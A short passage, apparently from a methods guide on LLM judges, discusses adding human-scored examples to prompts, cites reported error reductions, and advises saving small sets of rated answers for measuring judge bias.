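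Scored examples in the prompt use a few human ratings. Thirty examples reduced GPT-5's error on clock drawings from 0.67 to 0.56, but Hashemi and colleagues found no significant improvement from examples in a pilot test with GPT-3.5. An answer used in the prompt can't also be used to test the judge or fit the correction. With only 30 or 40 rated answers, it is usually better to improve the anchors using other answers first, then use all the rated ones to measure the bias.
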